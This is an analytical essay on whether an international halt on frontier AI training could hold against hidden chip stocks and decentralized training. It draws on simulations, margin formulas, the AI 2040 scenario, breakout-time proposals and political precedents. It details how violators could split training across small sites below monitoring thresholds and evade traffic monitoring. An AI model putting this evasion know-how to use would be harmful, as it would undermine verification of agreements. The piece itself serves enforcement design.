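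Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network with 10 gigawatts of chips in 23 data centers, built beside existing American gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW to spare and joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The network could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Its links would carry 6 million gigabits per second, fast enough for ordinary training, in which the sites exchange updates after every batch. Each batch would take 4.8 seconds to process and each exchange about 0.22 seconds, so the distance would add at most five days to the run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

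Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across data center buildings near each other, and Nvidia has tested training across two sites 1,000 km apart.

Linking sites this large doesn't help anyone hide. The smallest site in the example draws 300 MW, about thirty times the size that analysts can usually identify in satellite images, and the work of burying cables between sites could also be noticed. Linking matters for a holdout that builds openly but lacks enough power in any one place, and for a party that openly leaves the halt and wants to combine its declared data centers. Enforcers can respond by treating linked sites as one cluster. The draft by Scher and colleagues already counts chips together if they work on one task. This rule also covers small hidden sites, but enforcers would still have the difficulty of finding them.

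### A simulation of very small sites

Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100e. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second. Each run can last up to two years, because a run that started later with better methods would overtake a longer one. The simulation searches for the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of compute.

Rahman first estimates how much compute at a single site would be as useful as the distributed run, allowing for drift between replicas and for compression. By this measure, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes hardware worth $1.6 million, 10^25 takes $31 million, and 10^26 takes $3.8 billion. Rahman then corrects for models that are too small for the amount of training. The result is quality-adjusted compute, the amount that would give an equally good model in a well-planned run at one site.

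The last column below, calculated from the simulation's figures, shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally good model if they were all at one site, at 40% utilisation and with the same number format.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips (H100e) | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Time for the same chips at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
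| 10^25 | 34 | 540 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 1,600 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 | 10 weeks |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 9,900 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 weeks |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | 46,000 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6 days |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 days |

The first row is a problem for a strict halt. Two unregistered sites with 16 chips each could break the 10^24 FLOP ban within two years, for less than the price of many houses in San Francisco. With so few replicas, the efficiency losses have little effect.

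At the bottom of the table the method is close to useless. Going from the Llama row to the last row multiplies the hardware cost by almost nine and the quality-adjusted compute by less than two. The loss in the last row breaks down as

2.5 × 10^26 operations × 0.39 for distribution × 0.21 for model size ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Even the first number in that calculation is low. At 40% utilisation, 75,000 H100s could perform 15 times as many operations in two years, about 3.8 × 10^27 in the 8-bit format that the simulation uses. The chips apparently spend most of their time waiting, because at this scale the simulation splits each replica between two sites, which must pass data back and forth over a slow connection. Roughly 400 H100s in one room could train an equally good model in the same two years.

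### Does this reach the frontier?

Rahman concludes that distributed training on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models as capable as current frontier models. The table does not fully support either claim. Its largest case is a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP ceilings that Miotti and Aguirre each propose.

The comparison with frontier models seems to rest on the GPT-5 row, which reaches that model's estimated compute only before correcting for model size. After the correction, even the $3.8 billion project gets 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is about one twenty-fourth of the largest publicly estimated run of September 2025 and less than a hundredth of the rough extrapolation for December 2026, 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

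The correction may be too harsh. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run afterwards, and Rahman considers the measure too pessimistic when they do this in moderation. But the model in the last row trains on 51 times the ideal amount of text, which is far from moderate. Even without the correction, the result would be 10^26 FLOP, a thirtieth of the extrapolated frontier.

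Better methods help the violator. DeepSeek-V3 used only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and in the simulation, seven small sites with $6.3 million of hardware in total reach that amount. However, frontier developers have the same methods and far more compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the frontier did not advance, after about four and a half years 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve as much as 3 × 10^27 FLOP does with current algorithms.

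Rahman also generously assumes that the simulated developer never has to repeat any training text. The paper says the largest cases would need tens of trillions of tokens, but its formula for compute (six operations per parameter per token) gives about 235 trillion for the last row. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on a little over 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI. A violator would have to use the same text several times, and each repetition improves the model less.

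All of these numbers are large extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, while the simulated models have up to 310 billion parameters and the largest case has more than 2,000 replicas. Covenant-72B gives some support for the larger models and for heavy compression, where it did better than Rahman had assumed. It provides little evidence about large numbers of replicas, where the simulated losses are greatest, because it averaged only 17. With more pessimistic assumptions about models split across eight sites, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%, but new techniques could raise the true figure.

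The results are most reliable for low thresholds, because they require few sites and little extrapolation. Rahman also considers the precise values above 10^26 FLOP substantially uncertain.

### Sites of about 1,000 chips

A secret government project could use sites larger than 16 H100e. That limit matters to someone who wants to pass a registration check, but if the project's chips are missing from the registry anyway, the only limit is what inspectors can find. A site with 1,000 H100e looks much like a hospital or hotel from above. It has more than 60 times the memory of a 16 H100e site, so it could hold a far larger model and would need to be linked to fewer other sites.

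The table below applies Epoch AI's extrapolated loss, a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, to hidden chip stocks split into sites of 1,000 chips each. It assumes 40% utilisation and connections fast enough to keep the chips busy.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Sites | Loss factor | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 6 years | 37 years |
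| 100,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 1 year | 6 years |
| 500,000 | 500 | 3.4 | 3 months | 19 months |

At one site, the same stocks would take four years, five months and one month, respectively, to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Spreading them out slows training by a factor of two or three, which a government might well accept to avoid detection by satellite. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Nobody has published a run with 100 replicas of a frontier-sized model, but the experiments so far suggest that drift does less harm to larger models.

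The size of the hidden stock matters far more here than how the chips are arranged. A violator with 10,000 H100e would need years to reach the 2025 record even with the best possible network, while one with 500,000 would reach it within months even with an inefficient one.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

The simulation covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to many problems, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

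Chips spend most of their time in this stage generating attempts. A chip can do that without contacting the others if it has a fairly recent copy of the model, which in practice can be two to five updates old. The sites that generate attempts only have to receive new parameters occasionally and send back text.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralised run of this type as of December 2025. It used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. The company ran a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single site, so there is little evidence about how well distributed runs of this type scale.

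A violator could weaken a halt by further training a model that already existed when the halt began, thereby skipping the hardest part. Scher and colleagues would cap such further training at 10^23 FLOP, which a single cluster of 16 H100s could exceed alone in six months. Reinforcement learning at declared sites may also be hard to recognise with power meters.

If a model fails at every attempt on a problem, or succeeds at every one, reinforcement learning can't improve it on that problem because the scores are all the same. A violator could therefore use reinforcement learning to improve an old base model only on tasks the model can already do sometimes. How much the model would improve is unknown, and depends heavily on how capable the models in circulation are when the halt starts.

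### Countermeasures

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says inspectors must rule out both hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. Rahman rates six ways to do this, but the ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
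| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Slower connections would raise a violator's hardware costs. In the simulation, the hardware needed for 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. But the average American home already downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a cap low enough to be useful would slow connections across the country. Traffic monitoring also fails, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which would not stand out, and inspectors could not read the encrypted contents.

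A memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, would close the loophole for older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman estimates that a violator would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. The added cost would not stop a well-funded violator, but every extra site needs equipment, a location and people to maintain it.

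Whistleblower programs work better against a project spread across many sites than against one secret site because more people are involved. Even with only two technicians at each of 4,706 sites, more than 9,000 people would know something, although many might not know what the chips were for. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training. Such a scheme would be less effective against a state that can choose loyal staff and punish informers.

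Inspectors would have to visit all the suspected sites at about the same time, because systems like Decoupled DiLoCo keep running when one group of chips goes offline.

The registry matters most, because a violator who scatters chips needs more of them. Suppose an audit leaves 10,000 H100e unaccounted for. In one undetected hall, they could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. Split among 16-chip sites, they would do the equivalent of only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the Llama row of the simulation. To compensate, the violator would have to divert many more chips, and each diversion would give auditors another chance to notice that chips are missing.

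New chips could make it even harder to spread a training run across many sites. One proposal would let chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group. Rahman expects this to block distributed training, but the DiLoCo training method was designed for slow connections, so the permitted speed between groups would have to be very low. Existing chips lack such features, and most cannot have them added later. A violator could also combine older unregistered chips with newer ones in a single run, which is another reason to register old hardware.

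No countermeasure in the table rates above medium against a state, which could keep its own companies' chips off the registry. Enforcers would then depend on checks that do not require the state to be honest, such as intelligence and the delivery records of foreign memory makers.

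## Models of how many years a halt could hold

Better training methods let the same chips produce a more capable model each year, so a hidden stock of chips that is harmless when a halt begins may become dangerous later. How long that takes depends on how far the violator is from a dangerous model at the start and how quickly methods improve. Estimates of the yearly improvement range from about threefold to sixtyfold. A safety margin that would last four years at the low end would last about one year at the high end.

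### How fast training methods improve

In the calculations below, g is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. If g is 3, the same result takes a third as much compute a year later.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared the compute that older and newer language models needed to predict text equally well, and estimated that g was about 3. Text prediction gives a consistent measure over many years, but it misses the gains in problem-solving that come from later stages of training. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of about 6 captures more of those gains because it uses models' scores on a range of tests.

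A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, estimated 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Catching up takes less compute because a follower can train on the leader's answers, use published methods and skip the experiments that failed.

The gap between China and the United States gives a rough check on these numbers. According to Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A sixteenfold shortage should put China two and a half years behind if g is 3 and eight months behind if g is 60, so the higher value fits much better. The comparison is loose, because Chinese companies also rent chips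 abroad and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Still, it suggests that copying leading models takes far less compute than developing them first.

The right estimate therefore depends on the violator's goal. The catch-up range applies to a project that only has to match the models that existed when the halt began, since it can copy them. If the project aims to surpass those models, 3 to 6 is a better guide because there is nobody to copy.

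### How much progress would survive a halt

All of these estimates come from years when companies ran ever larger experiments. A halt would end the large experiments, but many new methods may not need them. Early research that MIRI cites found that developers had tested about two-thirds of recent innovations on less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that about two-thirds had needed less than 10^22 FLOP. Monitoring would start at those levels under the draft by Scher and colleagues, so chip controls alone would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

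Others think that scale matters much more, and one estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on it. Both claims could be true. A small team might need little compute to discover a method, but the method might not save much compute until someone uses it in a very large run. Methods that work in small tests also sometimes fail in large ones, so a project that could not run large tests would waste some of its compute on bad ideas.

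A member of Scher's team guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Because the gains compound, the yearly gain g would fall to its cube root, from 3 to about 1.4 or from 6 to about 1.8. The team member calls this a gut estimate, but it makes 1.5 a reasonable value to try for a halt that restricts research as well as chips.

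### The margin calculation

Suppose the hidden chips could do only a hundredth of the computing that a dangerous model needs. After t years, better methods have made those chips worth g^t times as much, so the shortage disappears when g^t = 100, or

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g).

| Yearly gain (g) | Origin of the number | Years until a hundredfold shortage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Assumed for a halt that also restricts research | 11 |
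| 3 | Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 4.2 |
| 6 | Epoch AI, test scores | 2.6 |
| 16 | MIRI researcher, low estimate for catch-up | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI researcher, high estimate for catch-up | 1.1 |

A hundredfold shortage is hard to achieve if matching today's frontier is already dangerous. In one year, about 240,000 H100e could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a rough extrapolation of the frontier to December 2026. To keep the hidden stock a hundred times smaller than that, enforcers would have to limit it to 2,400 H100e, about 0.005% of the 50 million that probably exist.

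If the dangerous level is a hundred times beyond today's frontier, a violator with 240,000 hidden H100e would fall short of it by a factor of a hundred. An audit might plausibly limit hidden chips to that number, which is about 0.5% of the world's stock. Nobody knows what the dangerous level is, and this uncertainty affects the result as much as any uncertainty about chips.

The logarithm in the formula also means that the halt lengthens slowly as enforcers find more chips. Each time they cut the hidden stock to a tenth of its size, the halt can hold 2.1 years longer if g is 3 and 5.7 years longer if g is 1.5.

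### When a violator should start training

The margin calculation gives the time until a training run of fixed length becomes possible. A real violator would also choose when to start the run and how long to make it, because it can be worth waiting for better methods.

The limit on useful run length follows from a short derivation. Suppose a developer has to finish by a certain date and fixes its chips, methods and budget at the start of the run. Starting T years before the deadline gives it T years of computing, but with inputs that are worse by a factor of e^(−gT), where g here stands for the continuous growth rate of all inputs together. The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g. Writing the three sources of growth separately gives

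T = 1 ÷ (gH + gS + gI),

where gH is the growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, gS that of software and gI that of investment. At current rates the three add up to about 2.7 a year and T is 4.5 months. Rahman assumes restrictions that slow all this growth, which raises T to 740 days. That corresponds to a sum of about 0.49, or combined growth of about 1.6-fold a year.

A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips gets no better hardware and no larger budget, so the longest useful training run depends only on gS, the rate at which training methods improve. The limit is 11 months if methods improve threefold a year, under seven months if they improve sixfold, and two and a half years if they improve by 50%. Developers can update some of their methods during a run, so these limits are approximate.

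Waiting and training can now go into one formula. If the stock would need Y years with today's methods, and g is again the yearly gain, the earliest possible finish is

(1 + ln(Y × ln g)) ÷ ln g years after the halt begins,

unless Y is shorter than the longest useful run, in which case the violator should start at once. The next table applies this to four stocks at 40% utilisation. The first three could belong to a cheating party. The last is roughly what China would have as a holdout at the end of 2026, if it has a tenth of the world's chips.

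| Stock (H100e) | Today's frontier, g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | 100 times today's frontier, g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 years | 3.9 years | 2.7 years | 19 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 14 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 500,000 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |
| 5 million | 2.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 4 years | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |

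If matching today's frontier is dangerous, a halt can hold only against small hidden stocks of chips. At the top catch-up rate of 60, even 10,000 H100e would match the frontier in about 16 months. If the danger lies well beyond the frontier, the halt lasts much longer, but its length depends mostly on how fast research advances. With 100,000 hidden H100e and threefold progress a year, a violator would need six years to get a hundred times past the frontier. Finding nine-tenths of those chips would add two years, while slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would add nearly eight.

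A project with a 20% chance of being discovered each year has a 26% chance of staying hidden for six years and less than a 5% chance for fourteen. A violator would probably face a lower yearly risk while it waits with its chips switched off, because it would use little power and need few staff.

A Chinese holdout could get a hundred times past today's frontier in roughly two to four years using only the chips it already owns. Making more chips in its own factories would shorten that time.

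### What the calculation leaves out

AI systems that speed up research could shorten all of these periods. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within the next year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated some mathematics. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. If such systems doubled the rate of progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the hundredfold margin would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

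If a halt on training still let owners run existing AI systems, someone could use those systems to search for better algorithms, and the power use would look like permitted inference. A hidden project could do the same on its own chips, but it would have to divide them among running AI systems as researchers, testing their ideas and training the final model.

The calculation also ignores changes in the violator's stock. Any factor f that makes the violator's compute more or less useful moves the project's finish date by about ln(f) ÷ ln(g) years, provided the violator still has reason to wait. If smuggling doubles the stock, the project finishes about eight months sooner when g is 3 and 1.7 years sooner when g is 1.5. Splitting 500,000 H100e among 500 sites makes them about 3.4 times less useful, which delays the project by just over a year when g is 3 and by three years when g is 1.5. Slowing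 research makes every other control delay a violator longer, because better methods take more time to offset it.

The value of g is also unlikely to stay constant. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, which would slow progress, or someone may find a much more efficient way to learn, which would end the halt regardless of the formula. The formulas are much better for comparing policies than for predicting how many years a halt would hold.

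### The hidden project in AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate what a secret project could do under an agreement. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the two countries pause all new training runs in 2029, then restart research under shared rules in 2030.

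The governments start by finding the chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year, the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e in the scenario. About 1% of sales remain untraceable, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners retired the chips. The governments then find half of that 1% with satellite images and offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

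In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, gives a slightly lower success rate, with the governments tracing 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that this number is Alexander's and that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

AI Futures Project's team estimates how much of the missing compute a secret project could get. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. The team's 80% range for what the project could get without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Its median at the time of publication was 1.5 million H100e. One branch of the scenario uses about 500,000 H100e.

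The 1.5% and 500,000 figures are more consistent than they seem. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, and 500,000 is only 0.25%. Not all untraceable chips would be in a secret government project, since many would belong to scattered private buyers and some would no longer work.

Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that their owner gains a decisive advantage. The team reasons that compute drives progress and the project would have very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100e would be used for AI research and development, and a project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of that amount.

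Under the margin formula, a two-hundredfold shortage lasts ten years only if g, the yearly gain, is below 1.7. It would last less than five years if g were 3, and about three years if g were 6. With the median of 1.5 million H100e, a decade requires a g of about 1.5 or less. The team's own model has more parts than this formula, but the comparison suggests that its conclusion depends on a large slowdown in research.

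Plan A is designed to cause that slowdown. It calls for AI to advance mainly through more computing power, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not data centers. If regulators let permitted companies use more chips but hold back new methods, the secret project falls behind.

The team is also confident because it thinks the other side would very likely detect a project of this size. It expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will settle whether such a project exists. A participant in the online discussion of the plan thought espionage was over 70% likely to expose a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips. Spread over ten years, that is about 11% a year.

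### Doubts about the model

The team says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them. It has asked for more research on ways to prevent and detect them. The top of the 0.1% to 1.4% range is 14 times the bottom, and that difference alone changes the time to a given capability by 2.4 years if progress is threefold a year, or by 6.5 years if it is 1.5-fold.

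One critic argued that a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e would have enough hardware for more than a million human minds and would lack only the right algorithm. This relies on a common but very uncertain estimate that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the same as one H100. The team replied that this is a reason to limit algorithms and let compute grow. The critic then asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the forbidden methods, a problem the model does not fully resolve.

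Others object that the plan would make almost all AI research public. This is meant to let rival laboratories and outside auditors check each other's work, but researchers on a secret project could read it too. One critic wants research kept secret instead, with cleared researchers and penalties for spreading new methods. The team is open to stricter rules but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

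One contributor to the scenario would prefer to restrict chip supply, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thinks this would often gain 15 to 30 years. If algorithms become 1.5 times more efficient each year, gaining 15 years requires a roughly 440-fold shortage of chips. If they become three times more efficient each year, it requires a 14-million-fold shortage. The claim is plausible only if restricting chips slows research a great deal, which is doubtful given the evidence that many innovations need few chips.

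### Why a full halt would be different

Plan A stops training for about a year and then permits progress that both sides can monitor. Its estimate of more than a decade therefore does not directly apply to a halt that allows no frontier progress. Some of the differences suggest that such a halt could hold for longer, and others suggest a shorter time.

Permitted AI progress makes a secret project less threatening. By 2034 in the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e, so the hidden 500,000 are less than 0.001% of the total. By 2035, permitted AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and a government could use them to defend itself and detect cheating. In a full halt, the hidden stock keeps its share of the world's compute, and a project that gets slightly past the frozen frontier has more advanced AI than anyone else. AI Futures Project's team thinks 100,000 hidden chips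 would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring one after a complete shutdown.

A full halt would leave the secret project with no new public research or stronger models to learn from, and if the halt restricted research, the project would have to make most advances itself. Chip production could also stop, which would remove a source of diverted chips. A halt could therefore hold longer than Plan A against a project that has to invent its own methods, but it would be weaker against one that has already learned enough to pass the frontier.

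### A limit based on breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would set the halt's limit by breakout time instead of compute. Breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, which it would set at two to three years. The proposal defines dangerous AI as a system that can improve itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological attack. The approach borrows from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

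The extra time allows for error. If the designers aim for three years and fall short by a factor of three, governments still have a year to react, compared with four months if the designers had aimed for one year.

The target is harder to set for AI than for uranium because permitted models help researchers build their successors. According to the proposal, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will therefore take less time than an earlier fifth. The higher the permitted level, the shorter the breakout time. Uranium enrichment also speeds up toward the end, since most of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium comes in the early stages. By the proposal's estimate, fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the present pace, so it calls for destroying the parameters of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. Even that might not gain much time, because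 models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind and no government can recall every copy.

The number of chips in existence makes a breakout time of two to three years even harder to reach. If the United States left the agreement openly and used its roughly 36 million H100e for training, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP in three years. That is about 450 times the compute of a frontier run in December 2026, not counting any improvement in methods. A three-year breakout time is therefore realistic only if dangerous AI needs more than 450 times the compute of that run, or if most of the chips are destroyed or disabled under the agreement.

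The permitted stock would also have to shrink to keep the breakout time constant. If methods improved threefold a year, owners would have to give up two-thirds of their chips each year, leaving the United States with 1.3 million after three years. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, owners would have to give up one-third each year. The proposal allows for this in principle, because it would lower the permitted level whenever a new method leaked, but governments and companies seem unlikely to agree to it every year.

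Breakout time is still a useful target for parties to an agreement because it covers open withdrawal as well as cheating. Setting this target would also require negotiators to state how long they would need to detect a violation and respond. The target can't bind a holdout, whose breakout time depends only on what it already has.

### MIRI's answer to the secret-project objection

MIRI's answer to the objection that countries would sign an agreement and then cheat is to keep secret projects small and make them very risky for the country that runs them.

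A member of the team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. Some would be chips that owners hid before the agreement, and others would be modified gaming processors. The team member expects this number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them. A halt could last much longer at the low end of this range. If g is 3, a violator with 10,000 H100e would need almost four years to match today's frontier, while one with 500,000 would need six months.

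The team would therefore monitor researchers too. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom do the critical work. Auditors could work inside companies that used to do frontier research, much as two government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. The draft's list of approved training methods would also keep a secret project from testing its ideas at scale on declared chips. The team admits that it has not yet defined forbidden research precisely, and that all of this becomes harder if AI systems can do the research themselves.

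Deterrence is the last part of the answer. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused inspection. A country that feared such an attack might not cheat even if it seemed to have a good chance of succeeding. But the threat would lose most of its force if leaders did not share that belief, and a cheating government is the least likely to share it. Carrying out the threat against a nuclear-armed state would also be dangerous.

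Enforcers would struggle to know how much time was left, since nobody would be training models at the frontier. They could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they thought a cheater might have, and see how far it got. MIRI's writer is undecided about such a project, which would replace guesses about g with measurements but would also mean building the systems that the halt exists to prevent.

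### Would politics end a halt first?

Both agreements that Alexander compares with Plan A ended for political reasons. The Iran deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, took effect in February 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its predecessor, START, was in force for 15 years.

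Two cases are too few for a reliable average, but their durations can be compared with the technical margins. Threefold yearly progress would have made a hidden stock of chips 13 times as useful over the 28 months before the United States left the Iran deal, and more than 500,000 times as useful over New START's 12 years before its suspension. With 1.5-fold yearly progress, the stock would have become 130 times as useful over the same 12 years.

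If research continued at its usual pace, a halt would therefore probably fail for technical reasons before political ones, unless the agreement was as short-lived as the Iran deal. If governments slowed research to about 1.5, the technical margin could reach a decade or more, and politics would become the more likely cause of failure. At either pace, a halt could fail within months if it began with a large hidden stock of chips and the dangerous level was close to today's frontier.

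An AI agreement might be more politically fragile than New START, because companies would press for permission to train new models throughout a halt, whereas neither side expected economic gains from a few extra warheads. It might be less fragile than the Iran deal, which mainly restricted one country's programme in exchange for sanctions relief, because the United States and China would both give something up.

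How long a halt lasts also depends on its legal form. In an interview with Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, expects a deadly AI incident to push the two presidents into a direct deal instead. Unlike New START, the Iran deal did not have the Senate's approval, and one president could abandon what another had agreed. A direct deal could start a halt within weeks, but the halt might last no longer than the two leaders' terms in office.

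Hamamoto reports that five of Plan A's writers put the chance of the plan happening at 3% to 15%, compared with 25% to 50% for a race at nearly full speed. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

Plan A expects any deal to decay, so it would use the time the deal provides for safety research and aim to finish within a decade or two. It would also greatly increase the number of chips in the meantime. Some critics call these chips "dry tinder" because a government could use them for forbidden training as soon as the deal collapsed. A halt that stopped chip production or dismantled existing chips would leave that government with less hardware.
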